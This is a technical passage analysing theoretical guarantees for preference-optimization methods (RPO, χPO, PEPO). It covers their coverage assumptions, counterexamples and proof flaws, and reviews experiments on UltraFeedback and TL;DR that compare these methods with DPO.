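[√6 · K(C² + 1)√log(M/δ) + 4 KL(π* ‖ π_ref)] / (4√n).

For a candidate reward r, let e_r be its error on the difference in reward between two responses. The coverage coefficient C is based on a ratio: the average of e_r when one response comes from π* and the other from π_base, divided by the root mean square of e_r over the pairs that raters compared. C is the largest value of this ratio over all r in the class, or zero if that value is negative. It is small if any reward that is wrong about the comparator must also be wrong about the compared pairs, where the data would reveal the error. C² is at most the largest ratio between the probability of a pair under (π*, π_base) and its probability in the data.

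This is a single-policy guarantee, but it concerns the comparator and the baseline together, so Liu and colleagues require the data to cover π_base. The preferred responses are a natural baseline because they come from the data. If the comparator is the baseline, the average error and C are both zero. The theorem then guarantees a policy nearly as good as the baseline, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. The KL term is usually minor. For example, best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most log 16 ≈ 2.8 from the reference policy, which adds no more than 0.011 to the bound at n = 60,000.

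The proof uses two facts about the game. The returned policy has the highest minimum, so its minimum is at least the comparator's. And the adversary could always have picked r*, so the returned policy's minimum exceeds its true relative value, KL penalty included, by at most L(r*), once η is accounted for. Together they bound the gap by the largest value, over all r, of

E[e_r] + (L(r*) − L(r))/η + β KL(π* ‖ π_ref),

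where the expectation takes one response from π* and one from π_base. Let Δ be the root mean square of e_r on the compared pairs. The first term is at most CΔ, by the definition of C. A reward that is wrong on those pairs also fits the choices worse, and with high probability L(r*) − L(r) is at most −2Δ²/K² + 3 log(M/δ)/n for every r at once. The benefit to the adversary grows in proportion to Δ and the cost in proportion to Δ², so the total cannot exceed C²ηK²/8 + 3 log(M/δ)/(ηn) plus the KL term. Inserting η gives the theorem.

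The printed constants are somewhat too small because the proof bounds the squared Hellinger distance between two choice distributions from below by their squared total variation distance, when only half of that is guaranteed. K, however, is larger than necessary. The proof uses 1/K as a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function over the relevant range, but the smallest slope there is e^(R_max)/K. Using that value would reduce this factor from about 22,000 to 150 at R_max = 5. Neither correction affects the 1/√n rate.

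The formula for η does not use C, because C is unknown. If C were known, setting η proportional to 1/C would replace (C² + 1)/2 in the bound with C. For C = 10, this would reduce the value from 50.5 to 10.

For realistic reward models, the bound on the gap is too loose to be numerically useful. With R_max = 1, C² = 2, n = 60,000 and a linear reward on 2,048 features, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly 30,000 and the bound is about 18, although the gap cannot exceed 1. The sharper slope lowers the bound to about 7. The theorem describes which policies the method can compete with and how the gap shrinks, but not how good a particular trained model is.

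Liu and colleagues also extend the result to new prompts. If no prompt is more than c times as frequent in use as in training, the bound against the best policy grows by at most a factor of c. To argue that their benchmarks meet this condition, they plot the prompts' 1,536-dimensional embeddings along two principal directions. Overlap in two directions is weak evidence that the condition holds for every prompt.

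### Where convexity enters

The theorem applies to the game in its original order, but RPO solves the game in the exchanged order, which can have a different solution. Liu and colleagues connect the two using Fan's 1953 minimax theorem. Its condition on policies holds automatically, because any mixture of two policies is a policy and the objective is concave in π. The reward class must be compact, and the objective must be "convex-like" in the reward. This means that for any two rewards r₁ and r₂ in the class and any weight α, the class contains a single r₃ under which the objective is, for every policy, no higher than the α-weighted average of its values under r₁ and r₂.

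A class that contains every weighted average of its members satisfies this, since L(r) is convex and the other terms are linear in r. Linear rewards with a convex set of weights form such a class. The reward functions of fixed-size neural networks generally do not, because the average of two networks' outputs need not be the output of any network of that size.

Under this condition, both orders have the same value, but extending the bound to RPO also requires that they give the same policy. They do, because the KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each reward. The policy that solves the original game and RPO's policy must both be best responses to the adversary's reward in the exchanged game, so they are the same policy and the bound holds for RPO too.

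### A counterexample with two reward functions

Huang and colleagues show that the condition is not a technicality. They construct a problem in which DPO plus imitation loses the single-policy guarantee, although the original game keeps it. The class contains only two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, of which r₁ is true. The important prompt has four responses:

| Response | Reference probability | r₁ (true) | r₂ |
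|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The comparator always answers a₀, which the reference policy gives half the time, so its concentrability is only 2. The n comparisons contain 2n responses drawn from the reference policy. The probability that none of them is a₁ or a₂ is (1 − 1/n)^(2n), which is at least 6% for every n of 2 or more and approaches 13.5% as n grows.

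When that happens, r₁ and r₂ fit the data equally well. They also have the same imitation loss, because swapping a₁ and a₂ turns one reward into the other and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. Huang and colleagues break the tie in favor of r₂. The policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(r₂/β), and the odds of a₂ against a₀ are e^(1/(2β))/n. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the odds are 22 to 1, so the policy nearly always gives a worthless response that no rater has seen.

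In general, a₂ overtakes a₀ when β is below 1/(2 log n). The theorem of Liu and colleagues sets β = 1/√n, which is below this threshold for every n above about 75. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap in this range is at least 1/16, whatever the weight on the imitation loss. A larger β avoids a₂ but leaves a gap on a second prompt, where a₀ has a small positive reward, the other responses have none, and the strong KL penalty stops the policy from moving fully to a₀. The lower bound on this gap falls only as 1/log n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves it, while a bound of order 1/√n would shrink by a factor of about 32.

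In the original game the policy commits first. If it relies on a₂, the adversary chooses r₁, which gives a₂ zero reward. No policy can guarantee more than 0.5 on this prompt, and a₀ achieves that with the smallest KL penalty. In the exchanged game the adversary must first commit to r₁ or r₂, and the policy then shifts toward the rare response that scores higher under that reward. Adding all weighted averages of r₁ and r₂ to the class would fix this. The adversary would choose the equal average, which rates a₀, a₁ and a₂ all at 0.5, and the policy would choose a₀ more than 99% of the time at n = 1,000 and β = 0.05.

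The counterexample depends on a tie being broken the wrong way. Random tie-breaking would halve the probability of failure, but that probability would still not vanish as n grows. Imitating the dataset's preferred responses instead of samples from the reference policy would not help either, because the preferred responses include neither a₁ nor a₂, the only responses on which the two candidate policies differ. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. A large network can represent far more than two reward functions and may come close to the average of any two, which would reduce the damage. The counterexample rules out a general theorem for nonconvex classes, but it does not show that RPO fails with any particular network.

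The guarantee for the original game holds for general reward classes, while RPO's holds for convex ones. Huang and colleagues obtain a single-policy bound for general classes by replacing the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence.

### Experiments from 2024

Liu and colleagues tested RPO by training a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 60,000 prompts, and a fine-tuned Gemma-7B on the much smaller Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. They chose η = 0.005 by performance on held-out prompts and took the other settings from published training recipes, so they didn't use the theorem's formulas.

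GPT-4 judged the responses for every result in the table below. The win rates over the reference policy come from 150 held-out prompts. MT-Bench scores answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate, adjusted for response length, against a version of GPT-4 on 805 questions.

| Policy | Win rate over reference | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reference | | 5.09 | 7.2% |
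| Mistral, DPO | 77.3% | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Mistral, RPO | 79.0% | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Gemma, reference | | 7.27 | 8.4% |
| Gemma, DPO | 67.3% | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Gemma, RPO | 71.7% | 7.92 | 15.5% |

RPO matched or beat DPO on every measure, usually by a small margin. It won 56% of direct comparisons on the held-out prompts with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. The standard error for 150 judgments is about 4 percentage points, so neither result clearly differs from an even split. A variant that divides the imitation loss by response length raised Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 45.3% with DPO to 49.9%. On the basic version of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the two methods tied at 54.2%.

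Liu and colleagues also found that the log-probability of the preferred responses fell much less under RPO than under DPO, which they interpreted as reduced overoptimization. But RPO trains on that log-probability directly, so the result mainly confirms that the extra term works as intended. Direct evidence would have to show that response quality keeps rising during training under RPO where it falls under DPO. Barla and colleagues tested DPO plus imitation on UltraFeedback in 2026 and found that it did worse than both the chi-squared method and an ensemble of policies.

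## Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

RPO keeps DPO's KL penalty and adds an imitation term, whereas Huang and colleagues change the penalty. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), differs from DPO in one line of the loss. Its single-policy guarantee holds for both convex and nonconvex reward classes, but the theorem requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy, and in many datasets they do not.

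### How far reward accuracy carries over

A reward model can be accurate on the responses in its data and wrong about the responses that training moves the policy towards. The chi-squared divergence measures how much worse the error can get. Its definition is

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = ½(C(π) − 1),

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses and C(π) is Huang and colleagues' coverage measure, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. A chi-squared penalty is therefore a direct penalty on poor coverage.

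Let e be the reward model's error on a response, and let ε be its root mean square over the reference policy's responses. The average size of the error on the new policy's responses is

E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) × ε = √C(π) × ε.

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It becomes an equality when the error is largest exactly where the policy has raised probabilities most, so √C(π) is the true worst case. We can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, but the same argument works for the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from π_ref.

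KL divergence does not measure this. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that response by 1 but is right about everything else, so ε is 0.001. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time has about the same KL divergence from the reference policy as one that removes responses holding about 65% of the reference policy's probability and rescales the rest.

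| Policy | KL divergence | C(π) | Largest possible average error at ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the rare response 10% of the time | 1.06 | 10,001 | 0.1 |
| Keeps about 35% of the reference probability | 1.06 | 2.9 | 0.0017 |

The KL penalty is the same for both policies, although the possible error is about 59 times larger for the one that favors the rare response. In general, KL divergence is at most log C(π), while the possible error grows with √C(π). The error can therefore exceed the penalty for any weight β when coverage is poor enough.

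### The one-line change to DPO

DPO works because the best policy under a KL penalty reveals the reward that produced it. To get the same property from another penalty, write the penalty as β E_ref[f(π/π_ref)] for a convex function f. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one response to another must not help. So for every response with positive probability,

r(x, a) = β f′(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) + Z(x),

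where Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels in a comparison. For KL, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which leads to DPO.

The trick fails for chi-squared alone, where f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1. Because f′(0) is finite, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation no longer holds for them. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 0.1. If the better response's reward is higher by 0.2 or more, the best policy always gives that response. Reward differences of 0.5 and 1 therefore produce the same policy, so the policy's probabilities do not determine the difference.

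Adding a KL term solves this problem. The combined penalty has f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, and its derivative is

φ(z) = z + log z.

Because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, the optimal policy never reduces a response's probability to zero. Each reward difference now corresponds to a different policy. In the example, the better response gets a probability of about 96% when its reward is higher by 0.5, and about 99.97% when it is higher by 1.

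The χPO loss for one comparison is therefore

−log σ(clip[β φ(π(winner | x)/π_ref(winner | x)) − β φ(π(loser | x)/π_ref(loser | x))]).

DPO uses log z instead of φ(z) and has no clipping. The clip restricts the difference to the range [−2R_max, 2R_max]. Huang and colleagues show that φ(z) = z + γ log z gives the same guarantee, up to a constant, for any γ in (0, 1], so the weight on the KL term can be very small.

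### The probability ratios that each penalty permits

The change matters most for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The ratio π/π_ref averages 1 over the reference policy's responses, so at least one response has a ratio of 1 or less. Under a KL penalty, every other ratio is at most exp(R_max/β) times that one. Under the combined penalty, φ can exceed its value at that response by at most R_max/β, which limits every ratio to 1 + R_max/β.

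| β, with R_max = 1 | Limit with KL | Limit with χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 21 |

The same β does not make the two penalties equally strong, so it is fairer to compare the methods at the same limit on the ratio. A KL penalty needs β ≈ 0.42 to hold the ratio to 11, the limit for χPO with β = 0.1. If two responses are equally common and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the KL policy produces that one 77% of the time, while χPO produces it 96% of the time. A KL penalty strong enough to restrain rare responses therefore also discards much of the evidence in the data about common ones.

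The limit applies to good responses too. If the reference policy solves a kind of problem 1% of the time, χPO with β = 0.1 can raise that to at most 11%, even when the reward model is perfect. The method therefore suits reference policies that already give good answers fairly often.

The limit is also tight per token for long responses. A 100-token response reaches a ratio of 11 when each token becomes 2.4% more likely.

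### The guarantee and its three terms

Let Π be the class of policies that training searches, |Π| the number of policies in it, and V_max a limit on the implicit rewards that the next part explains. Write

K = V_max e^(2R_max) √(log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator policy π* at once,

gap ≤ constant × [K√C(π*) + βC(π*) + K²/β].

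The term K√C(π*) is the reward error on the comparator. βC(π*) is the bias from the penalty, which makes the comparator look worse than it is. K²/β is the overoptimization error, the part of the error on the learned policy that the penalty does not offset. Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization error. At β = K/√C(π*), all three terms are equal, and the gap is at most a constant times K√C(π*).

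The proof treats the learned policy π̂ as a reward model, with implicit reward r̂ = βφ(π̂/π_ref). χPO chooses π̂ by maximum likelihood, so r̂ is accurate on pairs of responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, its error under any policy π is at most a constant times K√C(π). The policy π̂ is also the best one for r̂ under the combined penalty, since the definition of r̂ satisfies the equation for the best policy exactly. The gap is then at most the sum of two parts:

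- the reward error on the comparator plus the comparator's penalty, and
- the reward error on π̂ minus π̂'s penalty.

The second part is at most cK√C(π̂) − ½βC(π̂) + ½β, where c is a constant. Because a linear term grows faster than a square root, the first two terms together cannot exceed a constant times K²/β, however poorly the data cover π̂. The guarantee for χPO therefore does not depend on all-policy coverage. With a KL penalty, the subtracted amount would be at most β log C(π̂), which grows too slowly to offset the square root.

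The proof assumes that KL divergence never exceeds D_χ². This is false for a policy that always gives one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, where the KL divergence is 0.69 and D_χ² is 0.5. The paper states the correct inequality, KL ≤ 2D_χ², elsewhere, and using it in the proof changes only a constant.

The bound is too loose to certify a particular model. With a well-chosen β, the paper's explicit version is 68K√C(π*). For R_max = 1, V_max = 2, C(π*) = 2, δ = 0.05 and n = 60,000, even a class of only two policies gives a bound of about 11, although the gap cannot exceed 1.

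### What the theorem assumes

Realizability here means that Π contains the best policy for the true reward under the combined penalty. That policy depends on β, so a network that can represent it for one value of β may not be able to for another.

The theorem also requires bounded implicit rewards. For every policy in Π and every two responses to a prompt, the difference in βφ(π/π_ref) must be at most V_max. This limits every ratio in the class to roughly V_max/β, which looks like assuming good coverage of all policies. Huang and colleagues reply that the target policy itself has no ratio above about R_max/β, so one can discard every policy that breaks the limit and still keep the target. DPO cannot do this because its target may need a ratio of exp(R_max/β). The theorem also gives a faster rate than the limit alone would. Putting the limit into an ordinary all-policy bound and choosing the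 best β would give a gap that shrinks as n^(−1/3), while the theorem's gap shrinks as n^(−1/2).

For a language model, V_max can be very large. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token response 10% more likely, the ratio is about 190 million, and at β = 0.05 the implicit reward is over 9 million. Clipping the loss removes V_max from the error on the data, but the final bound still depends on it. Huang and colleagues avoid V_max with a second method, χ²-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model with bounded scores and then optimizes the policy by reinforcement learning. χ²-RLHF replaces the ratio in the penalty with π/(π_ref + ηπ), which never exceeds 1/η. It needs additional prompts, but no human comparisons for them.

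The assumption most often broken in practice is that both responses in every comparison come from π_ref. C(π) measures coverage of the data only if this holds. If other models wrote the responses, a policy can stay close to π_ref and still give answers unlike any that raters compared. Barla and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4. A developer fine-tuning a smaller model cannot get GPT-4's probabilities for its responses, so they cannot replace π_ref in the loss with the true source either.

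The theorem also relies on Bradley–Terry choices, and Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences.

### Setting β without knowing the coverage

The best β is proportional to 1/√C(π*), but a developer does not know which comparator is worth competing with or how well the data cover it. Setting β = K does not require knowing either, but the bound is then proportional to K·C(π*) instead of K√C(π*). The number of comparisons needed to reach a given gap therefore grows as the square of C(π*).

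| C(π*) | Increase in the bound | Extra data for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 16 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 100 times |

C(π*) is small for comparators close to the reference policy and large for those far from it. Best-of-16 sampling, for example, has a C(π*) of at most 16.

Huang and colleagues also prove that when a class of bounded rewards defines the policies, a single β achieves the better rate for all comparators. But this β depends on the true reward and the coverage of every policy, and they say it is unclear how to find it from data. Even K is uncertain, since it contains R_max. In practice a developer would train with several values of β and have people compare the results, which requires new feedback that is not included in the theorem.

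### An example in which no β rescues DPO

The two-reward counterexample to RPO also separates DPO from χPO. On its main prompt, the fitted reward may be higher for the rare, worthless response a₂ than for the safe response a₀. In this case, DPO and χPO fit the same wrong reward and differ only in how they turn it into a policy.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO lowers the probability of every response in the data, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to a₂. Even a₀, the best response in the data, falls from 50% to 4%. χPO raises a₀ to 99%, because the ratio limit keeps the probability of a₂ to at most 21 times its value under the reference policy, or about 1%.

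On this prompt alone, setting β = 1/log n, about 0.145 here, reduces DPO's gap to about 1/√n. But that β is too large for the second prompt, where a₀ leads by only log 2/(2 log n), about 0.05. The table gives the average gap over the two prompts when the fitted reward is the wrong one, calculated from the exact policies.

| Method | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1/√n | 0.25 | 0.25 |
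| DPO, best possible β | 0.025 | 0.0057 |
| χPO, β = 1/√n | 0.010 | 0.00006 |

Even with the best β, which a developer could not identify without knowing the true reward, DPO's gap is about 90 times as large as χPO's at a million comparisons, and the ratio grows with n.

### The summarization experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found consistent overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues tested whether χPO reduces overoptimization on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b on 92,900 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the dataset. The table shows win rates with standard errors over three training runs.

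| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform equally well. χPO better tolerates longer training and a badly chosen β. It still overoptimizes to some extent, since its win rate also falls by 8 points between two and four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, its policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty overall. Testing DPO at larger values of β would help to separate this effect from that of the chi-squared penalty's form.

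*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) offers a reason for the tie in the first row: chi-squared and KL divergence differ little when the policies being considered must stay close to the reference policy. The choice of penalty matters once training moves the policy further away.

The experiment departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the comparisons date from 2020 and Pythia from 2023, so the responses did not come from the reference policy. Second, the ratio z made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues searched over variants of the link and used z^(1/4) + γ log z in five of the six settings. This weaker penalty permits ratios of roughly (R_max/β)⁴. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, that is 160,000, compared with 21 for the original link and 485 million for KL. They say their proof extends to such penalties with a slower rate in n, but do not write out the analysis.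 The results are therefore better evidence for penalties that grow faster than KL in general than for the exact formula in the theorem.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Later work suggests that the weakness lies in combining a KL penalty with a greedy reward estimate. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lowers the estimated reward of each response by its uncertainty and then applies an ordinary KL penalty. It measures success by the penalized objective, which is the true reward minus the penalty. To come within ε of the objective's best value, the method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/(βε) times a single-policy coverage number. The paper also proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with KL. However, the method needs an uncertainty estimate for every response,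 and for neural networks that estimate is heuristic.

With a chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues find that the plain reward estimate is enough, and that the sample size needed to get within ε of the best penalized value does not depend on coverage. The penalized objective already favors policies close to the reference policy. The guarantee for true reward still depends on coverage, because a policy within ε of the best penalized value falls short of any comparator π* by at most ε + β D_χ²(π* ‖ π_ref) in true reward. Since ε is of order 1/(βn), the best β gives a gap proportional to √(C(π*)/n), the same as for χPO. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference between the penalties in small simulations and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, but not on language models.

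Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a different diagnosis in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, arguing that DPO does not properly enforce its KL penalty. Near the reference policy, the DPO loss contains a squared term that acts like the penalty, but it averages over the dataset's responses rather than the current policy's. As the policy moves away from the reference, the term stops restraining responses outside the data. To correct this, they multiply each comparison's loss by the product of the two responses' ratios π/π_ref, with a cap to keep the weights stable. They prove that without the cap, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on fresh samples from the current policy.

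That result concerns the loss and does not bound the suboptimality gap. It also would not help in the example above, where DPO fails even with the KL penalty fully enforced. Weights can change the influence of the responses in the data, but the raters never saw a₁ or a₂, and both candidate policies give the other two responses equal probabilities, so the two rewards would remain tied.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) questions how much pessimism matters. It proves that for a fixed model class, under conditions on that class, the expected gap of greedy optimization falls exponentially with the number of comparisons from the reference policy. This is consistent with the example, because there a₁ and a₂ become rarer as n grows. If each instead kept a probability of 1 in 2,000, the chance that raters see neither would fall from 13.5% with 1,000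 comparisons to about 2 in a billion with 10,000. But a language model can produce vastly more responses than any dataset contains, so some will always be too rare to appear, and the worst-case example is the better guide for those responses.

### Extensions of the chi-squared method

The original loss is sensitive to wrong labels because its logarithm gives heavy weight to comparisons whose labels contradict a confident prediction. *SquareχPO* (Zhou et al., 2025) replaces it with a bounded squared loss and keeps the chi-squared link. Its guarantees cover labels that an adversary has partly corrupted and labels with noise added to protect raters' privacy. Zhou et al. also find that the effect of corruption depends on whether it happens before or after the privacy noise is added.

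Other papers extend the analysis to other penalties and kinds of feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* adds numerical ratings to the comparisons and proves a single-policy guarantee for its chi-squared version. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, which averages over the reference policy's responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) covers a general family of penalties and extends the theory to training that collects new comparisons.

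Evidence from outside language models also favors chi-squared. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalizes changes in how often a policy visits each situation in its environment, and proves that a chi-squared penalty on these changes can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward. In its tests on environments with flawed rewards, the chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to its weight.

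## An ensemble of policies when the source of the responses is unknown

The chi-squared method's guarantee holds only if the reference policy generated the compared responses. In datasets such as UltraFeedback it did not, so a response can be common in the data but rare under the reference policy, or the reverse. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) prove that this mismatch can hurt performance, using a problem with three responses in which the best response makes up over half the data. For any number of comparisons greater than one, DPO at any β and the chi-squared method at any β up to 1/3 each have at least a 10% chance of a gap above 0.15.

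Barla and colleagues introduced PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), which does not require knowing the source of the responses. It trains several policies on separate parts of the data and gives a response a high probability only if all of them do.

### How PEPO builds its policy

PEPO splits the n comparisons into L equal parts and trains one policy, called a member, on each. All members share one frozen language model and differ only in small added weight matrices (LoRA adapters). Each adapter increases the parameter count by about 0.5% to 1.5%, so four members need little more memory than one.

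Each member minimizes the DPO loss with a shift λ inside the logistic function:

−log σ(β log[π(winner | x)/π_ref(winner | x)] − β log[π(loser | x)/π_ref(loser | x)] + λ).

λ supplies part of the reward difference, so the policy has to supply less. If response a won W of its N comparisons with b in one part, the theory's value of λ makes the member estimate a's chance of winning as W/(N + 2) instead of W/N. This has the same effect as adding two comparisons that a lost. For 7 wins out of 10, the estimate falls from 70% to 58%.

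Next, PEPO takes the lowest implicit reward that any member gives each response:

r⁻(x, a) = β min_ℓ [log(π_ℓ(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − ζ_ℓ(x)].

Here ζ_ℓ(x) is member ℓ's average of log(π_ℓ/π_ref) over the responses to x in the other parts. Subtracting it puts the members' rewards on a common scale. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reference policy then cancels, which leaves

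π̂(a | x) ∝ min_ℓ π_ℓ(a | x) e^(−ζ_ℓ(x)).

An example with two members, both with ζ = 0:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lower value | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 77% |
| b | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8% |
| c | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 15% |

The last column divides each lower value by their sum, 0.65. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. In the example, it could draw a response from member 1 and accept it with probability equal to the lower value divided by member 1's probability, which is 83% for a, 17% for b and 100% for c. If it rejects the response, it draws again. The accepted responses follow the PEPO distribution exactly, and 65% of draws are accepted on average.

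### The theorem

Theorem 3.3 of Barla and colleagues covers a finite table of |X| prompts and |A| responses, in which the policy for each prompt is free to take any form. Let π_data be the unknown distribution that produced the responses, and let C* be the average of π*/π_data over the comparator's responses. With L = ⌈3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ)⌉ members, with probability at least 1 − δ and for any β > 0,

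J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ √(C* e^(R_max) |X||A|²/n),

up to a constant, powers of R_max and logarithms. J_β is the true reward minus the KL penalty, so the gap in true reward is at most this bound plus β KL(π* ‖ π_ref). Against the best policy for J_β, a second bound shrinks as 1/(βn), with the largest ratio π*/π_data in place of C*.

The coverage number now refers to the data, and the reference policy matters only through the KL term. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1 in 4,000 under the reference policy but is common in the data. Its coverage number under the chi-squared method is 4,000. For PEPO, the comparator's KL divergence is log 4,000 ≈ 8.3, which adds 0.008 to the bound at β = 0.001. PEPO's bound also holds without tuning β to C*, whereas the chi-squared method needs that tuning for its best rate.

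When the reference policy generated the responses, the data always cover it, so a single-policy guarantee limits how much worse than the reference policy the result can be. This protection is lost when the source is unknown, because the data may then cover the reference policy badly. Rashidinejad and Tian give an example in which the initial policy is already the best in its class, but a good response that is rare in the data loses by chance. DPO, DPO plus imitation and the chi-squared method each make the policy worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. PEPO's theorem does not rule out such losses, because C* is large when the reference policy is the comparator.

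### The three steps of the proof

The first step, Lemma 3.4, is meant to show that PEPO's estimate of each response's reward, relative to the average response in the data, is no higher than the truth. It relies on a fact about coin flips: there is at least a 25% probability that W/(N + 2) is at or below the true chance of winning, however few comparisons a member has. Since the members' data are independent, the probability that all L estimates are too high is at most e^(−2L/7). The formula for L keeps the total probability of failure, over all |X||A|² combinations of a prompt and two ordered responses, to at most δ.

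Lemma 3.5 then uses pessimism to bound the gap. As in the linear case, only the error on the comparator remains, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most √(C* × the mean squared error on the data).

Lemma 3.6 bounds the mean squared error. A pair that makes up a share q of the data has about qn comparisons, so its squared error is of order 1/(qn). Weighting this by q gives 1/n for every pair, however rare, and adding up the pairs gives |X||A|²/n. The lemma's factor of e^(R_max) comes from converting win rates into rewards, but the proof bounds the error itself by a multiple of e^(R_max), so squaring it should give e^(2R_max).

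Lemma 3.4 has a more serious problem. Its proof fits each pair of responses separately, but ten responses form 45 pairs and a policy over them has only nine free reward differences, so the pairs cannot all be fitted independently. The proof also assumes that the shifted probabilities for the two sides of a comparison sum to one. They cannot if both shifts are positive, because a policy that underestimates a's chance of beating b overestimates b's chance of beating a.

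Barla and colleagues point out this second obstacle in the first version of the paper, from February 2026. That version allows ties, so the estimated chances of winning can be too low for both responses at once. It also subtracts a penalty from each response that shrinks as comparisons of it accumulate. The revised version drops the ties and the penalty. Its proof leaves the estimate arbitrary for a pair missing from a member's data, yet still treats that estimate as pessimistic. The ensemble alone does not fix this, because if no comparison affects a response, every member may leave it at its reference probability, and their agreement is not evidence of its quality. As written, the revised proof therefore does not establish the theorem for responses missing from the data.

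### The number of members

A larger ensemble is more likely to include at least one estimate that is low enough, but each member has less data. In the revised Lemma 3.6, the squared error grows as L², where L is the number of members, so the bound on the gap grows in proportion to L. The best choice is therefore the smallest L that still ensures pessimism. For one prompt, ten responses and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ⌈3.5 log 2,000⌉ = 27 members, whereas the language-model experiments use two to four.

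| Members | Limit on the chance that all overestimate a given comparison |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 32% |
| 27 | 0.04% |

With three members, the theorem's argument guarantees only that all of them are too optimistic about at most two comparisons in five. The true share may be much lower, because this limit holds even for the worst possible win probability and number of comparisons. Barla and colleagues tested ensembles of different sizes on one prompt with 20 responses, where the best response had a mean reward of 2.9 and the others had 1. Every ensemble size found the best response in all five runs, and three members learned fastest. The formula gives 32 members for this problem, which is far too cautious, though pessimism is also less necessary when the best response has such a large lead.

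### From a finite table to whole texts

The bound contains the factor |X||A|² because a table's entries must be learned separately for every pair of responses to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, so |A|² is about 10^900. The number of ensemble members grows only with the logarithm of this factor, to about 7,300 for a single prompt, but no dataset could be large enough to make the bound meaningful.

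The bound is uninformative even for a much smaller table. If each of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts had only the four responses collected for it, |X||A|² would be 960,000. With R_max = 1 and C* = 2, the bound would then be about 9 even with the constant, the logarithms and the factor L set to one, although the gap in reward cannot exceed 1.

The version of UltraFeedback used in the experiments has one comparison per prompt. With a tabular policy, only one member would learn anything about a given prompt, and the rest would stay at the reference policy. The theoretical shift would be infinite, because the winner has an observed win rate of 100%. A new prompt also has no responses from which to compute ζ. Barla and colleagues use a constant shift instead and report that its value made little difference.

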